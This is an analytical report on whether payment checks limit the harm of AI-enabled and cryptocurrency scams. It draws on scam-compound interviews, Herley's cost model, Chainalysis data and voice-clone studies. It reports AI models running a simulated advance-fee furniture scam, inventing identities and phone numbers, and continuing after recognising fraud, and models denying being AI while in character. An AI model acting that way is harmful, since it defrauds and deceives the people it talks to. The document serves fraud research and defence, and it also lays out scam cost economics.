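# AI-enabled fraud and cryptocurrency scams: do large transfers limit the harm?

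## What is being compared, and what is the claim about large transfers?

An online scam is a fraud in which a stranger lies to someone over the internet or phone to win their trust, then uses that trust to get money. Two kinds now attract most of the attention. In an AI-enabled scam, the scammer uses generative AI (software that produces text, speech or images on request) to write messages, hold conversations, or fake a voice, face or document. In a cryptocurrency scam, the victim's money is converted into cryptocurrency on its way to the scammer. Cryptocurrency is digital money that moves between addresses on a shared public ledger, which doesn't show the names of the people behind those addresses.

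Most scam payments pass through at least one intermediary, a firm such as a bank or payment app that handles the money between victim and scammer. One argument is that the size of the payments may limit the damage, because scams that ruin people need large payments and firms watch those closely. If so, the scams to worry about are automated ones in which AI talks to the victims and each victim loses too little for any firm to notice.

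### One victim, two scams

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) and divided the scams they described into three stages: hook, line and sinker. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) uses a similar breakdown: the ping (outreach), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). Both put everything to do with money into the last stage, which is too coarse for a question about payments. It helps to count four stages instead: contact, persuasion, payment and cash-out (turning the victim's payment into money the scammer can keep and spend).

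Helen, an invented victim, is a 58-year-old widow with $115,000 in savings. Contact begins one morning with a text that seems meant for somebody else. She says so, and the sender, who calls himself Daniel, apologises and keeps chatting. Within days he knows her job, her city, her family and whether she has ever invested. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had to collect this sort of information early on so that their team could decide whether a target was worth the time.

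Helen is the target of a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, in which scammers build a friendship or romance over weeks and then turn it into a false investment. Persuading her takes seven weeks. "Daniel" is several people with a script, who use ChatGPT to polish their English and draft replies from the chat history. (All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, reported using ChatGPT daily.) When Helen wants to see Daniel's face, the scammers satisfy her with a short video call using face-swapping software. Now and then "Daniel" mentions how well his investments are doing.

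Daniel then helps Helen open an account at an exchange, a firm that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency and back. She transfers $500 from her bank and buys a stablecoin, a token whose price is tied to a currency, usually the dollar. She sends the tokens to an address shown on a trading site that Daniel recommends. The site is fake. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica site, with its source code, cost a little over $200. The address belongs to a wallet the scammers control. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys to an address on the ledger, and anyone who has the keys can move the tokens.

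The site shows Helen a profit. She asks to withdraw $200, and the money arrives. Scammers often allow this because it makes the site believable. So she puts in $4,500, then $25,000, then $85,000. When she next tries to withdraw, the site demands a tax she can no longer pay.

The victim doesn't see the cash-out. The tokens move between addresses and are exchanged for other cryptocurrencies until somebody sells them for ordinary money. John Griffin and Kevin Mei traced such flows from addresses that victims had used. According to their abstract, reproduced in *More On Pig Butchering* (DSHR's Blog, 2024), the money leaves the cryptocurrency network in large quantities, mostly as Tether, a dollar stablecoin.

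Suppose instead that Helen still has her savings and is looking for garden furniture. She finds a free patio set on a buy-and-sell site and writes to the seller, so this time she makes the contact. A language model answers. Over a few messages, it persuades her that collection is awkward and that she should pay $70 for delivery, or $35 now and $35 at the door if she prefers. She sends the $70 through a payment app and nothing arrives. The scammer still has to get the money out of the app before somebody closes the account. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, gave this script to ten language models in a simulation with no human buyers. Squire adds that a working version would also need a real listing, an account that the site's moderators don't remove, and a way to move the money.

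After the $200 withdrawal, Helen's loss in the first scam is $114,800. A marketplace scammer would need 1,640 buyers at $70 each to take as much.

### Who bears the loss, and can anyone undo it?

Helen made all of these payments herself, so banks would call them authorised, even though she was deceived into making each one. If a thief had stolen her password and emptied her account, the payments would have been unauthorised. The difference strongly affects who bears the loss. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Phishing and Money Mules* that even carelessness on her part does not raise that limit.

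Victims who send the money themselves have much weaker protection. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, an episode of Patrick McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems, the software engineer Goregaokar tells American listeners that the bank is not liable for such a payment. McKenzie, a finance writer, thinks this is too simple and says liability varies with the case and the payment method. Britain has required banks to refund many of these victims since 2024.

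Payment methods also differ in how easily a payment can be reversed. An ACH transfer, the ordinary slow transfer between US bank accounts, can be recalled for several days. A wire transfer is very hard to get back. A cryptocurrency transfer is for practical purposes final once the ledger has recorded it, because no firm runs the ledger and none can cancel the entry. Stablecoins are a partial exception, because the company that issues a token can often freeze it at a particular address. Freezing keeps the money from the scammer but does not by itself return it to Helen.

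A scammer who receives a reversible payment has to move the money out of reach before a bank reverses it. To do this, the scammer uses a money mule, a person whose account receives stolen money and who passes it on. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $100 from a hacked account to a mule, who keeps $10 as commission and forwards $90 by an irreversible route. When the bank reverses the $100, the mule loses $90 and the thief keeps $90. Florêncio and Herley argue that a shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than a shortage of stolen passwords does. But their subject is unauthorised payments. In the romance-baiting scam, Helen did the mule's job herself when she turned her own bank balance into something irreversible and sent it.

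### Two labels for one scam

"AI scams" and "crypto scams" overlap, so it would be a mistake to compare them as separate categories. "AI-enabled" describes how the scammer persuades the victim, while "cryptocurrency" describes how the money moves. Daniel's scam is both, and the combination occurs in practice. The Cambodian network that OpenAI banned from ChatGPT in 2026 used AI-written dating personas to introduce people to false cryptocurrency investments, and one of its members had ChatGPT draw a fake trading screen.

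Official statistics are organised in the same way. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, sorts them by crime type, such as investment, non-delivery and extortion. It lists "Cryptocurrency" and "AI Related" separately as "descriptors", so one investment complaint could have both. The report also has a section on AI, the first in the centre's history according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The uses of AI that the magazine highlights, phishing emails and faked audio and video, are all means of persuasion.

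Whether a scam involves AI or cryptocurrency also doesn't determine how much the victim pays. McKenzie and Goregaokar discuss a woman who put $50,000 in a shoebox and handed it to a courier after a series of phone calls, with no cryptocurrency and presumably no AI. They also discuss a Hong Kong employee who sent $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. The useful comparison is between large and small payments, whether a person or an AI persuaded the victim.

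### The claim, premise by premise

Set out in full, the claim about large transfers rests on four premises:

1. To take a large sum from someone, a scammer must get it through one or more intermediaries.
2. Those intermediaries can see the payment and can stop it.
3. Their checks grow stricter as the amount grows.
4. Cheap persuasive content and small payments meet no such check.

According to this argument, large transfers limit the harm scams can do, and scams that rely on cheap content and small payments are harder to catch.

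No single author seems to make this whole argument. McKenzie and Goregaokar come closest. They argue that language models have made elaborate cons cheap to run, and McKenzie adds that the need to move money still constrains the people who run them. Neither concludes that large transfers limit the harm, and some of what they say counts against that conclusion. It is best to consider each premise separately, along with who supports it.

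Griffin and Mei's tracing supports the first premise, since the scammers they followed dealt with major exchanges. One exception is scams that use couriers to collect cash or gold from victims. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 a complaint. Even then, some firm has usually seen the victim withdraw the cash or buy the gold, because few people keep that much at home. So the premise probably still holds in a weaker form, which is that an intermediary sees the money leave, though perhaps not where it goes.

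The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a general argument for the second premise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so the main defences against misuse have to sit downstream of the model, where the attack meets its target, as email filters and browser warnings do. The argument extends naturally to payments, which are further downstream, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss payment size. McKenzie, who discusses payments directly, says that banks employ teams of analysts to find illegal transfers, and that even when these teams miss some, they make criminals' work harder and push them into identifying themselves or an accomplice.

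However, a bank that sees a payment may not recognise a scam. In a case like Helen's, according to The Paypers' *Inside the world of crypto scams*, the bank sees an unremarkable customer making legitimate-looking cryptocurrency purchases that sometimes grow quickly. Griffin and Mei's abstract raises a more serious problem. It says that scammers "interact freely with major crypto exchanges" and sent over 104,000 small payments that look like inducements to build victims' trust, much like the $200 that Helen got back. If that is right, the money passes through firms that could stop it, but much of it still gets through.

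Some checks are stricter for larger sums. Florêncio and Herley, writing around 2010, note that US rules let a bank delay a customer's access to deposits above $5,000. This can delay whoever receives the money, such as a mule, but does little to slow the victim who is sending it. Goregaokar says a bank may take a customer who wants to make a large transfer into a side room and question her, which is closer to Helen's position. McKenzie replies that scammers coach their victims on the right answers. McKenzie also objects to any check based on size, because a product that moves $500 can move $50,000 if someone uses it a hundred times, and he thinks gift card companies are very bad at noticing this. The third premise therefore holds only if firms watch the running total as well as each payment.

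People have defended the first half of the fourth premise, about cheap content, since soon after ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, warned that one scammer with a language model could run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel. The second half, about small payments, is weaker. Squire lists an account and a way to move the money among the things a marketplace scam still needs to work, and a firm can close an account whatever the size of the payments into it. "A weaker check" would be safer wording than "no such check".

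### Lower losses per attempt, or a ceiling on the total?

Suppose all four premises are roughly true. There are still two quite different things one might conclude, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *N* be the number of people a scammer approaches. Let *p* be the victim density, the share of those people who would pay if the scammer carried the scam through. Let *x* be the amount each would pay, and *s* the share of such payments that intermediaries stop for good. Then:

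- expected loss per attempt = *p* × (1 − *s*) × *x*
- total loss = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*) × *x*

On the modest reading, large transfers lower the expected loss per attempt. Because *s* is well above zero when *x* is large, the average attempt costs the public less than it would if nobody were checking. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that large-payment scams do less damage than small ones. If intermediaries stopped 60% of losses like Helen's, the average loss per persuaded victim would fall from $114,800 to $45,920, which is still 656 times the $70 lost on the patio set. They would have to stop all but one in 1,640 such losses to bring the average down to $70. Investment fraud, the kind Helen fell for, had the largest losses in the FBI's table for 2025, at $8.6 billion.

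The premises don't support the ambitious reading, that large transfers cap the total harm, because none of them limits *N*. A check that stops six payments in ten does so whether scammers approach a thousand people or a billion. The checks cap the harm only if they make the scam unprofitable, which depends on the cost of an attempt. If *c* is the average cost of an attempt, a scammer who keeps everything the victims lose will carry on as long as *p* × (1 − *s*) × *x* is greater than *c*.

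Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 5,000 would lose as much as Helen did. Each approach is then worth $22.96 to the scammer on average without checks, and $9.18 if intermediaries stop 60% of the money. If an approach costs $12, the checks make the scam unprofitable. If AI cuts that cost to $2, the same checks leave a profit of about $7 per approach, so the scammer has a reason to approach more people.

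## What does AI change in the cost of running a scam?

The $12 and $2 in that example are invented. The costs of a real attempt include finding the person, talking to them and getting the money out. Generative AI mostly lowers the cost of talking. How much that matters depends on how many of the people a scammer talks to never pay.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley modeled this problem. He wanted to know why scammers who write to strangers about hidden African fortunes keep naming Nigeria, a country many readers associate with this kind of fraud.

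### The price of talking to people who won't pay

In Herley's model a scammer faces *N* people. A share *d* of them, the victim density written *p* above, are viable targets. A viable target brings the scammer a net profit of *G*, and an attempt on anyone else wastes *C*. The scammer can't see who is viable but has clues, such as where a person lives or whether they have fallen for a scam before. Two rates describe how well the scammer uses them. The true positive rate, *tp*, is the share of viable people the scammer goes after. The false positive rate, *fp*, is the share of non-viable people the scammer goes after. The expected return is then:

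- (*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*) × *N*

The first term is the profit from people who pay, and the second is the money wasted on people who don't. For a scammer who pursues everybody, *tp* and *fp* both equal 1, and the scam makes money only if:

- *d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

*G* is the payment minus the cost of the attempt, so *G* + *C* equals the payment. The break-even density is therefore the cost of an attempt divided by the payment.

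Herley counts a target as viable only if the scammer gets the money. Someone who believes the whole story but whose bank blocks the transfer is an expensive false positive, because the scammer has already paid for the entire conversation.

Cheaper conversation lets a scam break even with fewer paying targets. The patio furniture script that Squire tested includes a $70 delivery fee. If a human scammer's time costs $5 per conversation, the break-even density is 5/70, so 1 target in 14 must pay. If a language model holds the conversation for 1.5 cents, the average charge in Squire's experiment, the density falls to 0.015/70, or about 1 in 4,700. The $5 is an assumption, and both results assume that conversation is the only cost. Nobody knows what share of targets would really pay.

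The $5 figure may well be too high. Squire cites UN investigators who estimate that traffickers have forced hundreds of thousands of people to run online scams, and a gang that pays its workers little or nothing may spend much less per conversation. At $1 per conversation, one target in 70 would have to pay, which is still about 67 times the share required with a language model.

Helen's romance-baiting scam could cover its wages without AI. If seven weeks of chat cost $500 for each target who stayed to the end (another assumed figure), one loss of $114,800 for every 230 such targets would cover that cost. AI can still make such a scam more profitable, especially in compounds where, according to Gressel and colleagues, conversation takes up 87% of the labour. The $70 scam, which has to succeed with 1 target in 14, may have needed AI, at least to run on a large scale. The worry about cheap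 content and small payments therefore has some basis, although the arithmetic so far counts only the cost of conversation.

### Why an implausible story used to pay

A scammer who would lose money by pursuing everyone has to choose whom to pursue. Herley argues that the Nigerian emails tell an absurd story about a corrupt official's millions because it puts off anyone likely to work out the truth halfway through. The first email costs almost nothing to send, and the expense begins when somebody replies and the scammer has to write back, perhaps for weeks. A more sensible story would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but the scammer would lose more on the doubters than they gained from the extra victims. In a catalogue of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named some other West African country.

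Herley also calculates that a scammer should keep adding less promising targets until the extra false positives cost as much as the extra victims bring in. Formally, this is the point where the slope of *tp* against *fp* has fallen to (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G*. In one of his examples, 1 person in 100 is viable, *G* is nine times *C*, and the scammer would rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The scammer then does best by pursuing 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the rest.

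With a $70 payment, that example implies a cost of $7 per conversation. If the cost falls to 70 cents and nothing else changes, the same rule has the scammer pursuing 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the rest. For a population of 10,000, the results are:

| | $7 per conversation | $0.70 per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people pursued (of 100) | 34 | 82 |
| Other people pursued (of 9,900) | 129 | 1,802 |
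| Conversations per paying victim | about 5 | about 23 |
| Scammer's profit | about $1,240 | about $4,400 |

The cheaper scam fails in a far larger share of conversations but earns more than three times as much. It finds 2.4 times as many victims and bothers 14 times as many people who never pay. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that AI-run scams are harmless, since it may only mean that scammers no longer need to be selective about whom they target.

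Cheap conversations also make it easier for a scammer to afford a run of failures. Herley imagines a scammer who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds about once in a thousand. After a thousand attempts, there is a 37% chance that the scammer has spent $20,000 without finding a victim. The scammer then has no good way to tell whether the plan is hopeless or just unlucky. At 1.5 cents per attempt, the same thousand failures cost $15. Herley thinks the rarity of victims helps protect them, because a scammer needs many examples of people who paid before learning to recognise them, and can't afford to find those examples. A scammer who can try a hundred thousand people for $1,500 may be able to afford to find enough of them.

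One of the defences Herley recommends, scam-baiting, also depends on *C*. Scam-baiters pretend to fall for a scam in order to waste the scammer's time, and in his model a few plausible fakes can do great damage to a scam whose real victims are rare. They do less damage when a language model handles the conversation, because running the model costs the scammer very little compared with an afternoon of a person's time.

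Herley has no data on success rates. He suggests that perhaps 1 person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for the Nigerian scam, but this is a guess, and he calls the widely circulated estimates of victims and earnings "little better than speculation". He also does not compare the profits from plausible and absurd emails, which he would need to do to support his explanation. Scammers may name Nigeria because they copy old letters that once worked. The model's break-even formula is simple accounting and holds whatever the reason for the absurd stories, but the claim that scammers behave according to the model remains untested.

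### Will a language model do the talking?

Squire's experiment, published in November 2026, tested whether current models will hold such a conversation when simply asked to. Ten models played the seller of the free patio set. The prompt never used the word "scam" and contained no jailbreak (trick wording to get round a model's safety training).

The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters. The credulous buyer needed only somewhere to send the money. The "progressive" buyer also wanted a delivery date and consistent terms. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept a reassurance such as splitting the payment. The guarded buyer did not send money to strangers and wanted evidence of a real person who could be found. Each model played 30 conversations against each character, for a total of 1,200.

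The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), and those conversations typically ended by the third turn. Running all 1,200 cost at most $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. That total includes generating the buyer's side, which a real scammer wouldn't have to pay for.

The models differed enormously. Each row below covers 120 conversations:

| Model | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Buyer left, or nothing settled |
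|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 89 | 12 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 1 | 55 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Grok refused every time. Opus seldom refused, but usually rewrote the deal so that the buyer paid nothing until the furniture arrived, which protected the buyer just as well. GPT and Sonnet offered those terms mainly when the guarded buyer pushed for them, and took money from most of the other buyers. Squire concludes that evaluators should measure safety by what happens to the buyer's money rather than by counting refusals.

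The guarded buyer paid in 21% of the conversations where the seller went along with the scam, while the other three buyers paid in 87% to 92%. Some sellers persuaded even the guarded buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of the conversations with this buyer, who paid in all 16.

Models sometimes ran the scam even after recognising it. In 472 conversations the seller's reasoning or messages identified a possible scam, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. In one of the 133, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement looked legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". This reasoning is understandable because the prompt left out the fact that the furniture didn't exist, and an honest but pushy seller could have written much the same instructions. The omission weakens the experiment as a test of whether models will knowingly commit fraud, but it makes little difference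 to a scammer, who can leave out the same fact.

Muse often warned the buyer directly, but this sometimes failed because the model playing the buyer mistook the warning for a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack a model by slipping instructions into the text it reads. In one conversation, the buyer ignored the warning for this reason, the seller went back to the pitch, and the buyer paid. A human buyer would presumably not make that mistake.

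A scammer needs only one model that complies, so Grok's refusals do little to raise the cost of running a scam. The four models with the lowest cost per payment, DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, refused once in a combined 480 conversations. DeepSeek cost at most a tenth of a cent per conversation, which would lower the break-even density for a $70 payment to about 1 in 70,000.

The 61% payment rate is very weak evidence of how people would behave, because the buyers were models instructed that they were in a simulation and given the conditions under which they would pay. The cautious buyer paid 92% of the time, which is unsurprising because it was willing to accept a split payment and the seller was prompted to offer one. Squire doesn't present the rates as comparable to those for humans. The costs are more applicable to real buyers, though a person might ask more questions. Even a conversation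 ten times as expensive would cost only 15 cents, for a break-even density of about 1 in 470.

### The costs that remain

Squire left out finding the buyers and running the payment accounts. Once conversation costs pennies, these are likely to be the larger expenses.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* cites an estimate from Socure, a company that sells identity checks, that using a deepfake to beat a standard check and open an account under a false identity takes roughly $20 and half an hour. If each account takes five $70 payments before the payment app closes it, and the scammer gets all the money out in time, the marketplace scammer needs 1,640 payments, and so 328 accounts, to match Helen's loss. Opening those accounts takes $6,560 and 164 hours of work. If 1 enquirer in 100 pays, the language model has to hold 164,000 conversations, which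 cost $2,460. The accounts cost more than twice as much as the conversations, and opening them brings back some of the labour that the model was supposed to replace.

The scammer also has to attract 164,000 people who want a free patio set, using listings that moderators keep removing. If each enquiry costs even 10 cents in lost listings and seller accounts, the break-even density rises from 1 in 4,700 to about 1 in 600. All of these inputs except Socure's estimate, the $70 and the 1.5 cents are assumptions, but they suggest that firms can make small scams much more expensive by closing accounts and listings quickly, without any check based on payment size.

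Criminals can rent tools that do some of the set-up work. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) describes Lighthouse, a Chinese-language vendor on the messaging app Telegram that sells hundreds of templates for fake websites and tools for putting them online. In 20 days, customers used it to create about 200,000 fraudulent sites aimed at well over a million potential victims. A total of one million would average only five people per site, so a scammer would lose little when somebody took one down.

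According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), device-code phishing rose 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, and the security company Huntress linked much of the rise to subscription services that include AI tools. In these attacks, the victim enters a login code that lets the attacker into their account. Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents, which suggests that the attackers used generative AI to personalise them. Writing a separate message for every target used to take a person's time. It is harder to attribute the rise itself to AI, because the subscriptions also supply the rest of the attack.

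### Do scammers who buy AI tools take more money?

Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, gave this testimony to the US Senate's aging committee in January 2026. The testimony compares cryptocurrency scams whose wallets had visible links on the public ledger to Chinese vendors of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models, with scams that had no such links.

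| | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven infers that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The table supports the first inference better than the second. AI-linked scammers take in about nine times as much money per day as the other group, but they also receive about nine times as many transfers, so the average transfer looks roughly equal in the two groups. It should be larger for AI-linked scammers if they were persuading each victim to send more.

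The Next Web compares AI-linked operations' total takings, which are 4.5 times those of other operations, with their daily transfers, which are 9.0 times as many. This would make each AI-linked transfer about half the size of the others, but only if both kinds of operation last equally long. Comparing daily takings with daily transfers is also flawed, because the takings figure is a median and the transfers figure is an average. Chainalysis puts the average cryptocurrency scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026). At that size, 35.1 transfers a day would bring in about $97,000, twenty times the median daily takings of AI-linked operations. A few huge operations probably pull the averages up, and the published figures don't show whether AI-linked scams take more or less per transfer.

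The average payment in cryptocurrency scams rose to $2,764 while AI tools were spreading, from a previous average that The Next Web gives as $782. Whatever AI did to costs, it did not push these scammers towards smaller payments overall.

A bigger problem is that successful gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools, because they have more money to spend and more victims to talk to. According to Burns Koven's testimony, scams that use phishing kits are also 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A kit of website templates is unlikely to multiply anyone's income by 688. Large operations probably buy more of everything, which would also explain part of the 4.5 figure for AI vendors. They also make more transactions, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot a link to a vendor.

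The comparison could also understate AI's effect. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchase. A gang that pays for ChatGPT by credit card would count as having no link, so the second group must contain plenty of AI users. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they bought the tools, and compare them with similar gangs that hadn't.

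After adjusting for trend and season, Chainalysis found that romance-baiting scams have taken in noticeably less money during the week of Chinese New Year since about 2022. In the testimony, Burns Koven uses this to show that people in East and Southeast Asia play a large part in these scams. The drop also suggests that the scams still depend on human workers, since language models can run through the holiday. However, the people on holiday may be the money launderers rather than the staff who write to victims.

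## How convincing are AI-written messages and cloned voices?

The holiday dip suggests that people still write most of the messages. How well a language model would do in their place matters because even cheap messages earn a scammer nothing unless they persuade someone.

Reports on AI and fraud often merge three separate rates: how often a message or voice passes for a human being or for a particular person the victim knows, how often it wins enough trust that the victim does what the scammer asks, and how often the scammer gets paid, which also requires the money to arrive. "Daniel" convinced Helen that he was real, got her to do what he asked, and received her money. Most experiments measure only one of these rates, and for ethical reasons researchers don't take people's savings to measure the last.

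### Who does the talking in a scam compound?

Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews.

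The figure of 87% is the share of labour devoted to conversation in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Trafficking victims sketched its floor plans, and people who worked in its personnel department confirmed the staffing numbers. About 260 staff contacted strangers and gained their trust. The other 40 or so managed the operation, took the scam victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. Other compounds may divide the work differently. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the labour a language model could do well.

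Most of the 34 insiders who discussed AI described using it to translate as well as to write. Fewer than 35% described trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once, and nobody reported a model running a whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying a model's developer for each message. The interviews ended in 2025, and the 1.5 cents that Squire paid per conversation suggests that cost is now less of an obstacle, although seven weeks of chat would use far more text than the sale of a patio set.

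Insiders consistently said that senior staff take over to extract the money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue even if models handle the earlier stages. If they are right, AI could replace most of the people who wrote to Helen, but a skilled human would still guide her through the $85,000 transfer and any questions from her bank.

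### A week of chatting with a person and a machine

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the trust-building by recruiting volunteers from a university community and its networks, 22 of whom finished the study. The participants believed they were chatting with two people as part of research on how relationships form online. One partner was a person, but the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long since superseded, with extra software to make its timing and style more human.

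Each participant texted both partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. The program sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, and participants accepted its apology for being forgetful.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in each partner in questionnaires. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would appear by chance about 7 times in 1,000 if the partners were equal). It did clearly better on emotional trust and feelings of connection, but its leads on reliability and on a scale for online trust were not statistically significant. Participants also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

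On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%, or roughly ten people and four. There are three reasons to be cautious about this gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred the tool. Finally, so few people installed either app that the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level in an exact test only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

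Even a much larger study of this kind would not show that people would hand over their savings. Installing a free app costs nothing, and the user can delete it a minute later. Participants also had more reason to trust the person making the request, whom they had met through a university study, than they would have to trust the sender of a wrong-number text. They had agreed to keep talking for a week, so the 46% excludes everyone who would have ignored the opening message. It can't be used to estimate *p*, the share of people approached who would pay. It can't be used to estimate *s* either, because no intermediary stood between the request and the install.

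The request resembles one step in a real scam. Daniel had to persuade Helen to open an account on the fake trading site and use it before she sent any money. Gressel and colleagues chose an app for this reason. Their result is evidence that a model can get some people to take that step, at least when they have already agreed to talk to it.

Some participants suspected the AI partner, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, but the task was also easier, because participants who knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine only had to compare them. Scam victims rarely get that hint. Asking the partner outright whether it was an AI would not have helped either. The researchers put five versions of that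 question to three models, 20 times each, and no model disclosed that it was an AI when instructed to stay in character.

### Why moderation filters found nothing wrong

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI companies' filters for harmful content would recognise a romance-baiting scam. They had a language model write 250 week-long dialogues covering the contact and trust-building stages, and three experts checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. They then ran every message through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google.

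The filters flagged 2.0%, 18.8% and 1.6% of the dialogues respectively, but every flag was for something irrelevant. One filter, for example, classified a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate at zero. Meta's filter did flag 97.6% of fake tax scams and 75.6% of fake online-shopping scams, so it could detect fraud when the wording made it obvious. The other two flagged none of those scams because they are designed mainly to catch abusive language.

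A zero is less surprising given that the dialogues stopped before anybody asked for money. Until that point, a romance-baiting scam consists mostly of ordinary friendly chat. The clearest evidence of fraud appears at the payment stage, often in a conversation with a human that the AI company never sees.

### How voice cloning works

Daniel relied mostly on text. Other scams depend on a voice, as when a caller posing as a grandson says he is in jail and needs bail money. Voice cloning, or making synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, starts with a recording of that person. Software turns the recording into a speaker representation, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds, largely independent of the words spoken. A speech generator then combines those numbers with new text to produce audio of the voice saying it.

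A short recording can be enough to clone a voice. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of 100 public figures from clips of conversational speech that averaged about 12 seconds. Voice-recognition systems like those some banks use also rely on speaker representations, which describe a voice as a set of numbers. They compare the numbers from a new recording with those on file and accept the caller if the two sets are close enough.

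A recorded clone can deliver a message but can't answer questions. For a live call, either a person has to supply the words or a language model has to generate replies fast enough for the cloned voice to speak without long pauses. The effort may be worthwhile for a scammer. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, review earlier research on phone scams and report that real-time conversation makes people more likely to comply, partly because it leaves them less time to think. People often go along with a scam call even after they have voiced suspicion. However, a live call also lets the victim ask something that only the person being imitated would know.

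### Can listeners tell a clone from the real person?

A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it imitates. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these two qualities separately with clones of 220 speakers. One group of listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. Another group heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. Tang and Groh asked only about identity. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked whether voices were human or AI-generated.

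| Experiment | Listeners | What listeners said | Cloned voice | Real voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, identity | 304 | "Same person" | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | "Same person" | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues, realness | 300 | "Real" | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | "Human" | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | "Human" | 70% | 72% |

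In both identity experiments, a clone passed as the same person roughly 85% as often as a second real recording did. The overall rates were far apart, probably because of the recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered a series of prompts through one web application, whereas Tang and Groh took separate recordings from interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different. In Tang and Groh's experiment, 91% of responses were "same" for two parts of a single recording, compared with 26% for two different people of similar age and accent. So a clone is much more convincing than a similar-sounding stranger, but it fails often enough that a scammer couldn't rely on it.

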